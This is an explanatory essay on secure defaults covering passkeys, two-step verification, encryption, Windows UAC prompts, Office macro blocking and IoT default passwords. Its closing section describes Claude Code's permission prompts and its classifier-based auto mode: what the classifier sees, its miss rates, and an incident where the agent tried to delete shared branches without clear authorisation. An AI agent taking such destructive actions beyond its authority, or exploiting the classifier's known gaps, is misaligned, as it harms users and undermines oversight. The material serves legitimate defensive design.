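One-time codes lack this protection. As the blog post *Passkeys are a trap. No they're not!* explains, people can type a code into the wrong website, and phishing kits such as Evilginx then immediately relay the password and code to the real site and take over the session. An attacker who steals a site's passkey database gains little, because it contains only public keys.

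A passkey's protection depends on the site doing its checks properly, and many sites don't. *The State of Passkeys* ran 15 types of attack against 103 websites that accept passkeys. It found that 53 were vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack, and 18 to critical ones that could take over accounts, delete passkeys or lock users out. Site owners can fix these flaws without involving users. A passkey protects only the sign-in, so malware on the user's computer can still steal the session that follows.

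### Syncing between devices

At first, the private key stayed on the device that created it. Someone with a phone, a laptop and a tablet had to register all three at every site, and anyone who lost their only registered device could no longer sign in. *Moving Beyond Passwords* (Reittinger, Glas and Pernul, 2026) describes how Apple, Google and Microsoft then introduced passkeys that sync. A credential manager, the program that stores passkeys and passwords, encrypts the private key and copies it through the company's cloud service to the user's other devices. A new phone gets the passkeys when its owner signs in to the cloud account.

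Syncing makes passkeys practical for most people, but it also lets attackers target the cloud account and the procedure for adding a device. The US standards agency NIST grades sign-in methods on three levels of assurance. Synced passkeys can reach only the second, while keys that cannot leave their hardware can reach the third. For most users the alternative is a password, and unlike a password, a synced passkey is useless to a look-alike site.

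### The defaults that Google and Microsoft chose

Before it promoted passkeys, Google changed the default for two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. It had been opt-in for years, but in 2021 Google began to enrol people automatically if their accounts had suitable backup details, such as a phone number. They could still turn it off. In February 2022 Google reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that compromises of their accounts had fallen by half.

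Unlike most figures on defaults, this one measures the outcome the setting was meant to improve. However, Google did not choose the accounts at random, and people who had kept their backup details up to date may have differed from other users. A before-and-after comparison would also reflect any other changes in Google's defences or attackers' methods over the same months. Still, a fall by half is large enough that two-step verification probably caused much of it.

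Google could enrol people in two-step verification without asking because it already had what it needed for the second step, but it cannot create a passkey on someone's phone without that person's approval. When Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in 2023, it began prompting people to create one and, if they had one, asking for it before the password. This was only partly a secure default, because people who ignored the prompts kept signing in with a password as before.

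9to5Mac credits the default with an increase of more than 350% in passkey sign-ins to Google among customers of Dashlane, a password manager. The increase came in the year to 2025, well after the change. The default may have taken effect slowly, as more people saw the prompts, but new phones and growing familiarity with passkeys would also have helped.

Microsoft first tested different prompts asking people to create a passkey. Leathern reports in *Rob's Notes 18* that prompts promising faster or safer sign-in worked better than those promising less hassle, and that about a quarter of the people who saw the prompts created a passkey. Microsoft asked the others again later. After it redesigned sign-in to put the passkey first for anyone who had one, password use fell by 10% and passkey use rose by 987%. The percentage rise was so large because few people had been signing in with passkeys.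 If the added passkey sign-ins replaced the lost password ones, there was about one passkey sign-in for every hundred password sign-ins before the redesign.

In May 2025 Microsoft made new accounts passwordless by default. This is a stronger default than Google's, because a new customer who does nothing has no password to steal. Existing customers can delete theirs. But some customers without passwords sign in with a code that Microsoft sends them instead of a passkey, and a fake site can relay that code just as it can relay a password.

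### A randomised trial of a passkey default

Reittinger and colleagues tested several designs on a European service for booking medical appointments, with 3,680 participants in 20 groups of 184. In one group, new users saw a passkey button and a password button side by side, in random order and with no explanation, and 18.5% created a passkey. In another group, the service started creating a passkey by default and offered the two buttons only if the user cancelled, and 55.4% ended up with a passkey.

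In the organ donor experiment, the opt-out default added little because most people agreed when asked directly. In the passkey trial, the default tripled the rate, even though most users who had to choose between a familiar word and an unfamiliar one picked the familiar one. This suggests that a default can have a large effect even when few people would pick the secure option unprompted, as long as they don't much mind it.

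With a gentler design that showed both options but made the passkey button larger and more colourful, 46.2% of new users created a passkey. The groups were small enough that the difference from 55.4% could be due to chance. Reittinger and colleagues prefer the gentler design for most sites because it leaves the choice visible. They would keep the stronger default for accounts where a break-in does the most damage, such as email, tax and password manager accounts.

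Timing mattered too. People who had just forgotten a password were among the most receptive:

| When the service offered a passkey | Neutral design | Most effective design |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | 18.5% | 55.4% (passkey by default) |
| Signing in | 14.1% | 52.2% (passkey by default) |
| Resetting a password | 21.2% | 54.3% (passkey by default) |
| Visiting the settings page | 11.4% | 27.7% (prominent button) |
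| Doing something else, such as booking | 8.2% | 17.9% (prominent button) |

The last difference was not statistically significant by the study's strict standard. About half of the people who started went on to finish, and none of the designs clearly raised that share. A default can bring people to the passkey screen, but many leave it for other reasons.

The first author owns the booking service. The analysis included only people who agreed to take part and completed a short survey. New users saw the survey after registering, so anyone whom the passkey screen deterred from registering would be missing from the figures. More than half of the participants had used passkeys before. The trial counted how many people created a passkey but not how many later used it.

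### Why people go back to passwords

Reittinger and Pernul studied longer-term passkey use in *No Password, No Problem?*, a large field study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. As Reittinger and colleagues summarise it, participants rated passkeys as easier to use and more acceptable than passwords with a second step. Habit, inexperience and wrong ideas about how passkeys work held them back at first. Problems with password managers and with syncing between different companies' devices appeared only after they had used passkeys for some time.

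Someone might create a passkey on an iPhone and then try to sign in on a Windows computer that looks for passkeys somewhere else. They can still approve the sign-in by using the phone to scan a code on the computer's screen, but typing the old password may be quicker. Any study that stopped at registration would count them as a success, even if they had this problem in the second month.

Misunderstanding passkeys can also make it harder to recover from a break-in. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people in a laboratory to investigate suspicious activity on Google, PayPal and LinkedIn accounts to which an intruder had added a passkey. Participants had trouble finding and removing the passkey, and some wrongly thought that changing the password was enough, even though the intruder's passkey works without it.

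### What the adoption figures measure

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops the standards behind passkeys, collects figures from companies that have introduced them. The nine in FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok. The 2026 edition, which Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* describes, covers 15 services:

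| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that could use a passkey | 93% | 90% |
| Accounts with a passkey | 36% | 38% |
| Passkeys' share of sign-ins | 26% of "all sign-ins" | 36% of successful sign-ins |
| Success rate with passkeys | 93% | 93% |
| Success rate with other methods | 63% | 78% |

The share of sign-ins made with a passkey seems to have grown much faster than the share of accounts that have one. People who already had passkeys may be using them more, but a change in the wording of the measure could also explain the difference. Passkey attempts succeed more often than others, so passkeys make up a larger share of successful sign-ins than of attempts. If the 2025 figure counted every attempt, the success rates reported with it imply that passkeys accounted for about 34% of successful sign-ins that year, which would eliminate nearly all of the growth. This is a rough calculation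 from averages, and the Alliance may have meant successful sign-ins both times. The set of companies also changed, and not all of them reported every figure.

The methods that passkeys were compared with also changed. In 2025 they included one-time codes and signing in through another company's account, such as Google's, while in 2026 they were passwords and traditional sign-in with a second step. The advantage of passkeys fell from 30 points to 15 while their success rate stayed the same, so the 2025 gap depended as much on the alternatives as on passkeys. Some failed password attempts may also be guesses by attackers, unless the companies filter those out.

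The FIDO Alliance exists to promote passkeys, and its participants are large companies that volunteered, so their results are probably better than average. Most websites don't offer passkeys. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) scanned the 100,000 most popular sites and found support on 11.3%, often only through an outside company's sign-in service.

Dashlane analysed millions of its customers' sign-ins from July 2025 to June 2026, rather than relying on companies' reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, passkeys made up 28% of the measured logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Google's share was the highest of any service in the report, but three years after it changed its default, more than seven in ten of the measured logins there still used another method.

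Dashlane's customers are not typical either. They have chosen to use a password manager, so they may be more interested in security than most people, but Dashlane also fills in their passwords for them, which removes much of the reason to switch to passkeys. The data may also leave out sign-ins with passkeys stored in Apple's or Google's password manager. Dashlane, like the Alliance, wants companies to adopt passkeys.

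Surveys give higher figures. In an April 2026 survey commissioned by the FIDO Alliance, which covered 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly sign in to online services, 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. That includes people with only one passkey. Together, the figures suggest that passkeys now account for a large minority of sign-ins at the services that promote them most actively, and a far smaller share elsewhere.

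### The password that still works

If an account accepts either a passkey or a password, a thief needs only the password. The fake page at examp1e.com can leave out the passkey option, or claim that it is temporarily unavailable, and ask for the password. Two-step verification is different because it adds a check to the password, while a passkey is usually an alternative to it.

Passkeys help even when an account still has a password. An attacker can't phish a password unless its owner types it, and someone used to passkeys may grow suspicious when a page asks for a password. All eight companies in the 2026 Index that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys, and three reported fewer account takeovers. However, the other seven companies did not measure phishing, and the eight that did were probably improving other defences as well. Diego Zavala of the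 Alliance advises companies to remove weak fallbacks once passkeys are in place.

A site that deletes passwords still needs a way to recover accounts for people who have lost every device or can't sign in for some other reason. If the site emails a recovery link, anyone who can read the email can take over the account. Text messages are no safer, because an attacker can persuade the mobile carrier to move the victim's number to another phone and then receive the code. Amft and others found that email alone was enough to resolve half of the lockouts they examined at sites with a second sign-in step, so an attacker with access to the owner's email could have taken over those accounts.

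Stricter account recovery locks out more real owners. A site can wait several days before restoring access, demand an identity document or require a second device that the owner registered beforehand. Each measure stops some thieves, but also some owners who have just lost their phone. An owner who is wrongly refused may lose years of photos or be unable to reach a bank account, and the site has to pay staff to handle the case.

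Passkeys reduce the number of these cases, because people can't forget them. The 2025 Index reported that the best result among its participants was 81% fewer help-desk requests about signing in. The cases that remain are harder, because a person with no password and no device has few other ways to prove who they are. Syncing helps, since a replacement phone can download the passkeys from the cloud, but its owner must be able to recover the cloud account. If someone keeps all their passkeys with Apple or Google, a single recovery procedure protects every account that uses them.

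### Dependence on Apple, Google and Microsoft

A passkey needs a credential manager, unlike a password, which people can write in a notebook and use on any device. The manager built into a phone belongs to the company that made the phone or its operating system. The blog post *Yep, Passkeys Still Have Problems* (2025), written by a passkey user, warns that people can't easily back up the passkeys in these built-in managers and can lose access to them permanently. If a company closes someone's account by mistake, that person may lose access to dozens of unrelated sites. The post recommends using a manager that allows backups or keeping passkeys in two places.

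For several years people could not move passkeys from one manager to another, as even *Passkeys are a trap. No they're not!* concedes. Switching from an iPhone to an Android phone therefore meant creating each passkey again. Defaults tied people more closely to one manager, since most save a passkey wherever the phone suggests. In Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*, the passkey vendor Corbado argues that Apple and Google, with 99% of the mobile market between them, steer consumers towards synced passkeys. Corbado says this is partly why fewer than 5% of bank customers activate the hardware-bound kind. Cost and inconvenience probably matter at least as much, because a bank card that can hold a passkey is more expensive and its owner has to carry it.

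The FIDO Alliance has developed Credential Exchange, a common format and procedure for moving passkeys between password managers. The old manager sends the passkeys directly to the new one in encrypted form, so the user doesn't have to save them in a readable file. Waichulis, a security columnist for 9to5Mac, notes that Apple added import and export to the iPhone before Google offered export. He still considers portability unfinished, along with reliable recovery and the removal of password fields from websites.

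Exporting passkeys reduces dependence on one company, but only for people who do it before they lose access to their account. It also creates a new risk, because a thief with an unlocked phone or a caller posing as technical support may be able to get the passkeys moved to another manager. Companies therefore have a good reason to require checks before an export, although these checks also make it harder to switch to another company.

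### Whether to make passkeys compulsory

Few services require their customers to use passkeys. LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan, has given the site's users until spring 2027 to switch. Christophe Frenet, Dashlane's chief product officer, wants more companies to move from "soft adoption to enforcing the change" (Biometric Update, *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability*).

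The argument for requiring passkeys is that attackers can keep phishing for passwords as long as they remain as a fallback. The company also has to keep running password resets and text-message codes alongside the new system. Google's 28% suggests that passwords may remain in use for many years if passkeys are only the default. A deadline also gives people a reason to make a switch they keep putting off.

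Requiring passkeys, however, also affects people who could ignore an optional one. In the 2026 Index, 10% of active accounts could not use a passkey. At a service with ten million active accounts, that is a million people who would need a newer device or another way to sign in. People who share a phone or borrow a library computer may find passkeys unworkable even if they can technically use them. The service must keep an alternative for all these people, and if it is weak, attackers will use it too.

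Forcing customers to use passkeys may also drive them away. The 15 professionals whom Reittinger and colleagues interviewed before the trial, nearly all from German organisations, expected threats to backfire. One said that warning users of a lockout in ten days would mostly alienate them. The trial did not test this prediction. Yahoo Japan's deadline will provide better evidence, particularly if LY publishes how many people stop signing in and how many need help to recover their accounts.

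A service can reduce these problems by removing passwords account by account. For example, it could wait until someone has signed in with passkeys on two devices before removing their password. This would protect the people least likely to need a password, but the accounts with the weakest protection would keep theirs longest.

Employers are in a better position to insist on passkeys. They choose the equipment, and an employee who loses a key can go to the IT desk in person, which makes recovery easier and safer. Many don't use this advantage. Help Net Security's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (2026) describes a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals by Yubico, which sells security keys, and Okta, which sells sign-in software. Although 87% said they knew about passkeys, the most common way to sign in at work was still a username and password,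 at 43%. About half had received a password when they started the job. The two companies think people keep whatever sign-in method they get on the first day, so they want employers to issue passkeys or security keys then. A survey can't establish that cause, and both companies would profit from the change, but the explanation fits the pension plan, where new employees mostly kept their initial settings.

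## Secure settings that stalled or were rolled back

In 2007, Microsoft added approval prompts to Windows, but people disliked them so much that it cut them back in the next version. Most of the successful secure defaults so far also came from a large company changing a setting for millions of people at once, so having a powerful company behind a default is not enough to make it succeed. Any feature the successes share may be just as common among the failures, so identifying which features mattered requires comparing the two.

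Encrypted email, the Windows prompts, a block on programs inside Office files, and passwords on connected devices ran into trouble for different reasons. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but in most of them a later design did better, and the change suggests what the earlier design lacked.

### Encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot. PGP, a program for encrypting email, has offered this since 1991. Each user has a public key and a private key. Ben encrypts a message to Anna with her public key, and only her private key can decrypt it. He can also sign the message with his own private key so she can check that it came from him.

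Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether ordinary people could sign and encrypt email with PGP 5.0. They chose that version because its interface was attractive by the usual standards and its maker advertised it to beginners. The 12 participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send a candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. After certain mistakes, the experimenter replied as one of the colleagues, for example to say that the message was unreadable.

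Only four participants sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message. Three sent the secret without encryption while they were exploring the program. Seven at first encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't read it, and only two of them corrected the mistake in time. One participant created a key pair for each of his colleagues, although they already had their own.

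The test was small, but its conditions favored PGP. Participants were told to encrypt, had an hour and a half to work it out, and got hints when they went wrong. Whitten and Tygar point out that people normally sit down to send an email and hope that something else is taking care of security, so they may give up if securing it proves difficult. In a 2015 test of Mailvelope, a more modern PGP program, nine pairs of participants still failed, and only one of those pairs managed to exchange public keys, according to BuzzFeed News.

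One of Whitten and Tygar's participants kept looking for a way to "turn on" encryption and seemed to think that it would then happen by itself. PGP didn't work that way, but WhatsApp has worked much like that since 2016, when it switched on end-to-end encryption for everyone. The app creates the user's keys, fetches each contact's public key from WhatsApp's servers and encrypts every message. PGP users also had to persuade their correspondents to install the software, whereas WhatsApp users already had the app, so an update could add encryption at both ends of a conversation.

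In return, WhatsApp's users rely on the company to hand out the right keys. If it supplied a false one, somebody else could read the messages. Two people can check their keys by comparing a code on their phones, but probably few do. PGP users were not much more careful. Of the eight people in the 1999 test who obtained their colleagues' keys, three wondered whether the keys were genuine, and none used the labels PGP provided for judging that. WhatsApp was easier to use than PGP because it took over the work that people had failed at.

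Meta did not make end-to-end encryption the default on Instagram, as it had on WhatsApp. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Meta promised in a 2022 paper to build it "by default across Messenger and Instagram DMs". Messenger began to get it by default in 2023, but Instagram got an optional version, which people in some areas could turn on for one chat at a time. Turning it on took four steps, by EFF's count, and EFF thinks few people knew about the option.

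In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove the option of end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages because "very few people" were using it, as Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* reported. The removal took effect on 8 May. Instagram can now access the content of direct messages, including images and voice notes, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

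Sifaoui (2026) objects in *Built to fail* that an opt-in feature available only in some regions will have few users whatever people want. The organ donor experiment supports her, because its opt-in version missed many people who were willing to donate. Low use of a hidden option is therefore weak evidence of low demand, though it isn't evidence of high demand either. Meta's statement gave no figures that would help settle how much demand there was.

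Encryption was hard to turn on in Instagram, but Meta could have fixed that. The more basic problem was that nobody with the power to make it the default had enough reason to. The work on Messenger took years, and a company that uses end-to-end encryption gives up access to its users' messages. Meta accepted these drawbacks for two of its services and didn't explain in its statement why Instagram was different. Its decision also shows a weakness of opt-in protections. Few people use them, so a company can cite low use as a reason to stop maintaining them, and the people who chose them lose the protection.

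### Windows Vista's approval prompts

Most home users of Windows have traditionally signed in as administrators, so any program they ran could change any part of the system. A program that arrived by email could turn off the firewall, for example. In Vista, released in 2007, Microsoft introduced User Account Control, which ran programs with ordinary rights even when an administrator started them. If a program needed more rights, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. It showed the prompt on a separate "secure desktop" to stop malicious software from faking the prompt or the user's answer.

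Microsoft's User Account Control was a secure default from a dominant company. It cost nothing extra and was already on when people bought the computer. In *User Account Control*, Fathi, the vice president responsible for the core of the operating system, presented Microsoft's own data on how the feature had worked and conceded that some people thought it had achieved the opposite of its purpose.

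In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (a session runs from sign-in to sign-out, up to 24 hours). After the first major update, this fell to a third. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer two prompts in a row, first from the browser and then from Windows.

Users approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the update. Most prompts presumably came from software that people wanted to run, so approving them was correct and the rates alone don't prove carelessness. A laboratory study provides stronger evidence, since only 13% of its participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi was concerned that people were answering out of habit.

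Windows 7 followed in 2009 with four levels of prompting, whereas Vista had only on and off. By default, Windows now asked when a program tried to change the system but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Microsoft also merged some duplicate prompts and rewrote the prompt text. When it tested new designs, 83% of participants could say why the prompt had appeared.

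To choose the default, Microsoft gave one group of early-version testers the new level and another group the old one, under which Windows always asked. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people became irritated once they saw more than two prompts in a session. They saw that many in about 1 in 7 sessions when Windows always asked and 1 in 24 with the new level.

Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malicious software got onto their computers. DeVaan doesn't say how many people took part, and infections were presumably rare, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. But one would also expect this result if people approved almost everything, in which case the extra prompts took up users' time and protected them very little.

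Under the quieter default, Windows allowed changes to its own settings without a prompt, and critics showed that a program already running on the computer could use this to turn the prompts off. DeVaan at first defended the design on the grounds that a malicious program would still have to get onto the computer. Prince (2009) reported that within days Microsoft made any change to the prompt setting require approval. People rarely change that setting, so the extra prompt interrupted hardly anyone, and without it an attacker could have switched off all the others.

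Vista's prompts did push developers to improve their software. Many programs had demanded administrator rights they didn't need, and the prompts gave their users a reason to complain. The number of different programs and tasks that caused a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The real improvement was probably smaller, because the two counts may not cover equally long periods and people install less software as a computer gets older. Even so, Fathi credits the prompts with a radical reduction in software that demanded these rights unnecessarily. Chrome's "Not secure" label may have put similar pressure on site owners.

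Windows Vista interrupted people too often with its permission prompts. Microsoft turned the prompts on first, and its customers clicked through them while developers rewrote their programs. By the time the prompts became less frequent, many people had learned to approve them without reading them. Google, by contrast, removed many of the causes of its HTTP warnings before it made the warnings the default.

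### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as one that fills in a monthly report. Attackers have long put harmful macros in email attachments. Before 2022, Office by default did not run these macros until the recipient clicked a button labelled "Enable content" in a banner. That took only one click, and attackers wrote text in the document to persuade the recipient to make it.

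In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that let users enable macros in files from the internet. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, when someone opens a labelled file with macros, Office checks whether the file is in a trusted folder, whether a trusted publisher has signed the macros, whether the organisation has set its own policy, and whether the user had enabled the file's macros before the change. If none of these applies, Office blocks the macros. Users can still bypass the block, but they have to open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock".

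The extra steps matter because they take the user out of the attacker's document. A user who has to look up how to unblock a file, instead of just clicking a button in a banner, has time for doubts and will probably come across a warning. An attacker can still include instructions for unblocking the file, but more recipients are likely to give up or become suspicious.

Microsoft began rolling out the block to users of preview versions on 12 April 2022. In July it withdrew the change after some customers complained. Sophos, a security company, wrote that experts had hoped for this protection for 20 years and lost it within 20 weeks. Microsoft called the withdrawal temporary and said it wanted to make the change easier to use. Security experts protested, as The Record reported, and the block returned on 27 July. Some business versions, which receive new features later, got it in October 2022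 or January 2023.

Companies relied on macros for everyday work, and Office did not recognise all of their files as internal. If an employee opened a spreadsheet on the company's own server through its IP address, Office could treat the file as coming from the internet. The macro stopped working and the employee could not see why. Microsoft's instructions now give a remedy for each common case. An administrator can mark the server as trusted, sign the macros or set a policy for the whole organisation.

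At first, the macro block broke files, and administrators did not know how to prevent it. Sophos's account suggests that Microsoft used the pause mainly to explain the change better, and the default survived once administrators knew how to keep their own files working. The exceptions weaken the block somewhat, because anyone who can save a file in a trusted folder, including an intruder, can get its macros to run. Microsoft therefore advises companies to use such folders sparingly.

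Attackers changed their methods before most users had the protection. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of attachments with macros in email attacks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns with container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, or with Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022.

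Containers let attackers keep the Mark of the Web off the files inside. Windows labels a downloaded disk image, but at the time of Proofpoint's report it did not label a spreadsheet inside the image. Office therefore treated the spreadsheet as a local file and offered the old "Enable content" button. Attackers could also leave out macros and put a harmful program, or a shortcut to one, in the container.

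Proofpoint attributes the shift to Microsoft's announcements, and the timing is consistent with that. But Microsoft had also disabled an older kind of Excel macro by then, and a single criminal group can change the monthly totals a great deal. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks and counted only those it had analysed. Wixey, a researcher at a second company, Sophos, describes a similar shift, with fewer detections of common Office formats and more attacks using archives and disk images, including obscure types.

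These figures don't show whether fewer people fell victim. A 175% rise from a small number may be less than a 66% fall from a large one, and a campaign can reach ten people or a million. The new methods often require more steps from the recipient, who must open the container and then the file inside it. On the other hand, Wixey notes that security software has more trouble inspecting archives. The macro block made an old and easy method less attractive, but the fall in macro attacks overstates the benefit because many of the attackers switched to other methods.

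### Default passwords on connected devices

Many internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers used to ship with the same password on every unit, such as "admin". If the owner didn't change it, anyone on the internet might have been able to control the device. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reconstructs how Mirai spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password combinations picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai on the new device, which then began searching too.

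If all 62 combinations were equally likely, a device that used one of them had a 16% chance of being broken into on the first visit. After ten independent visits, the chance was about 83%. With thousands of infected devices searching at once, they would soon find a vulnerable camera. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

The people behind Mirai used the devices to flood other computers with so much traffic that they stopped responding. Their targets included the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, the French hosting company OVH, and Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's domain name system.

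Device makers had little reason to prevent hijacking. A hijacked camera still worked, so its owner had no cause to complain or return it. Buyers could not compare the security of two cameras in a shop. Krebs and Dyn suffered the damage, but they were not the makers' customers. To give each device a separate password, makers would have had to pay for printing individual labels and helping people who lost them, while strangers received most of the benefit.

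Antonakakis and colleagues found that the sales and design decisions of a few manufacturers largely determined which devices Mirai infected. Those manufacturers could therefore have prevented much of the damage. But unlike with Let's Encrypt's free certificates, no one had a reason to pay for device security.

The UK's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that are shared between consumer devices or easy to guess, so each device must have its own password or make the owner choose one. Makers must also provide a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

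A ban on shared passwords would have stopped the original Mirai but not all of its successors. After its author published the code, other criminals adapted it. By late November 2016, one version was exploiting a flaw in how home routers accept remote management, and it caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom that no choice of password would have prevented.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. It covers most hardware and software with a digital connection and requires makers to deal with security flaws after the sale. Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises it as requiring security "by default and design". Makers must sell products in a secure default configuration and let users reset them to it, although a maker and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The 2023 guidance by the US, Australian and other agencies recommended secure defaults, and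 the Act makes them a legal duty.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable gives 11 December 2027 as the date when the Act will apply in full, including its requirement for secure defaults. So far only the reporting duties apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first report due within 24 hours. On 27 July 2026 the Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

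Makers still lack the technical standards that will spell out how to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In early July 2026 the European Commission proposed giving the drafters two more months to finish the standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). If the date for full application stays the same, makers will have less time to redesign their products once they know what "secure by default" means for a doorbell or a router.

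Other countries leave more to manufacturers. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes the American rules, a decade after the Mirai attacks, as inconsistent, with some requirements in state laws and wide discretion for manufacturers. A company that sells the same camera everywhere may find it simplest to follow the strictest law, which would also benefit buyers elsewhere. But it could instead sell a cheaper version in markets without such rules.

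The Act will also leave older devices largely unchanged. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that it generally covers products put on the EU market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, although the reporting duties apply to them anyway. The pension plan's new default did not apply to existing employees either, but they could sign up themselves, whereas the owner of an old camera may never learn that it has a problem. The camera can stay online with its factory password until it breaks.

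## Approval prompts in a coding agent, and the change of default in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began with approval prompts much like those in Windows Vista. By default, it asked before every file edit and command. In a March 2026 post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this a safe default but admitted that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

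A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before it runs. Suppose someone tells the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, then prompts the user before changing one of them, before installing a package and before running the test. It can't continue until the user answers. This is a fail-safe default, but like the airline's rule about passenger lists, it works only if somebody considers each request.

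In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether an action may run. Netlify and Chrome had turned on protections that most people lacked, whereas Anthropic replaced an existing one, the user's approval, because it had concluded that approval protected people poorly. Whether this made Claude Code safer depends on whether the check reviews actions better than users did.

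### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs.

Users can also write allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover a single test command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.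 An allow rule stores the user's approval for reuse, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, and a broad rule extends that approval to commands nobody has yet seen.

Some people who stopped approving each step were still supervising the agent. Earlier Anthropic research, summarised by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision works well for mistakes the user can reverse, but less well for a deletion that takes a second.

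Claude Code can describe its planned work and wait for approval before editing anything. Users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions, and Anthropic infers from the difference that many people approve the prompts by reflex. People probably do read plans more closely, because a plan comes once per task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about.

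However, someone can reject a plan just because they want the work done another way, so the 39% is a better measure of disagreement about the task than of the ability to spot danger. Developers seem to watch mainly for such disagreements. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

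As with Vista's prompts, a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 999 in 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests. To find out what people miss, researchers have to show them dangerous requests.

### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Programmers normally keep a history of their project's files, so they can review and undo such edits. For most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, a second AI model called the classifier decides whether the action can run.

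The classifier assesses how much harm an action could do and whether the user asked for it. In an example adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The classifier would block this, because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It also blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside services, unless the user has clearly authorised them. Anthropic's newer rules forbid some data transfers even with the user's authorisation.

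The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. It also doesn't receive the web pages and most other material the agent reads, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate scan checks that material for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

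When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a second attempt without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return. According to Anthropic's documentation, the action does not run if the classifier fails to produce a verdict.

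Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, because commands that matched them would skip the classifier. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Users can still write rules that forbid particular actions, and these hold in every mode.

### From an option to the default

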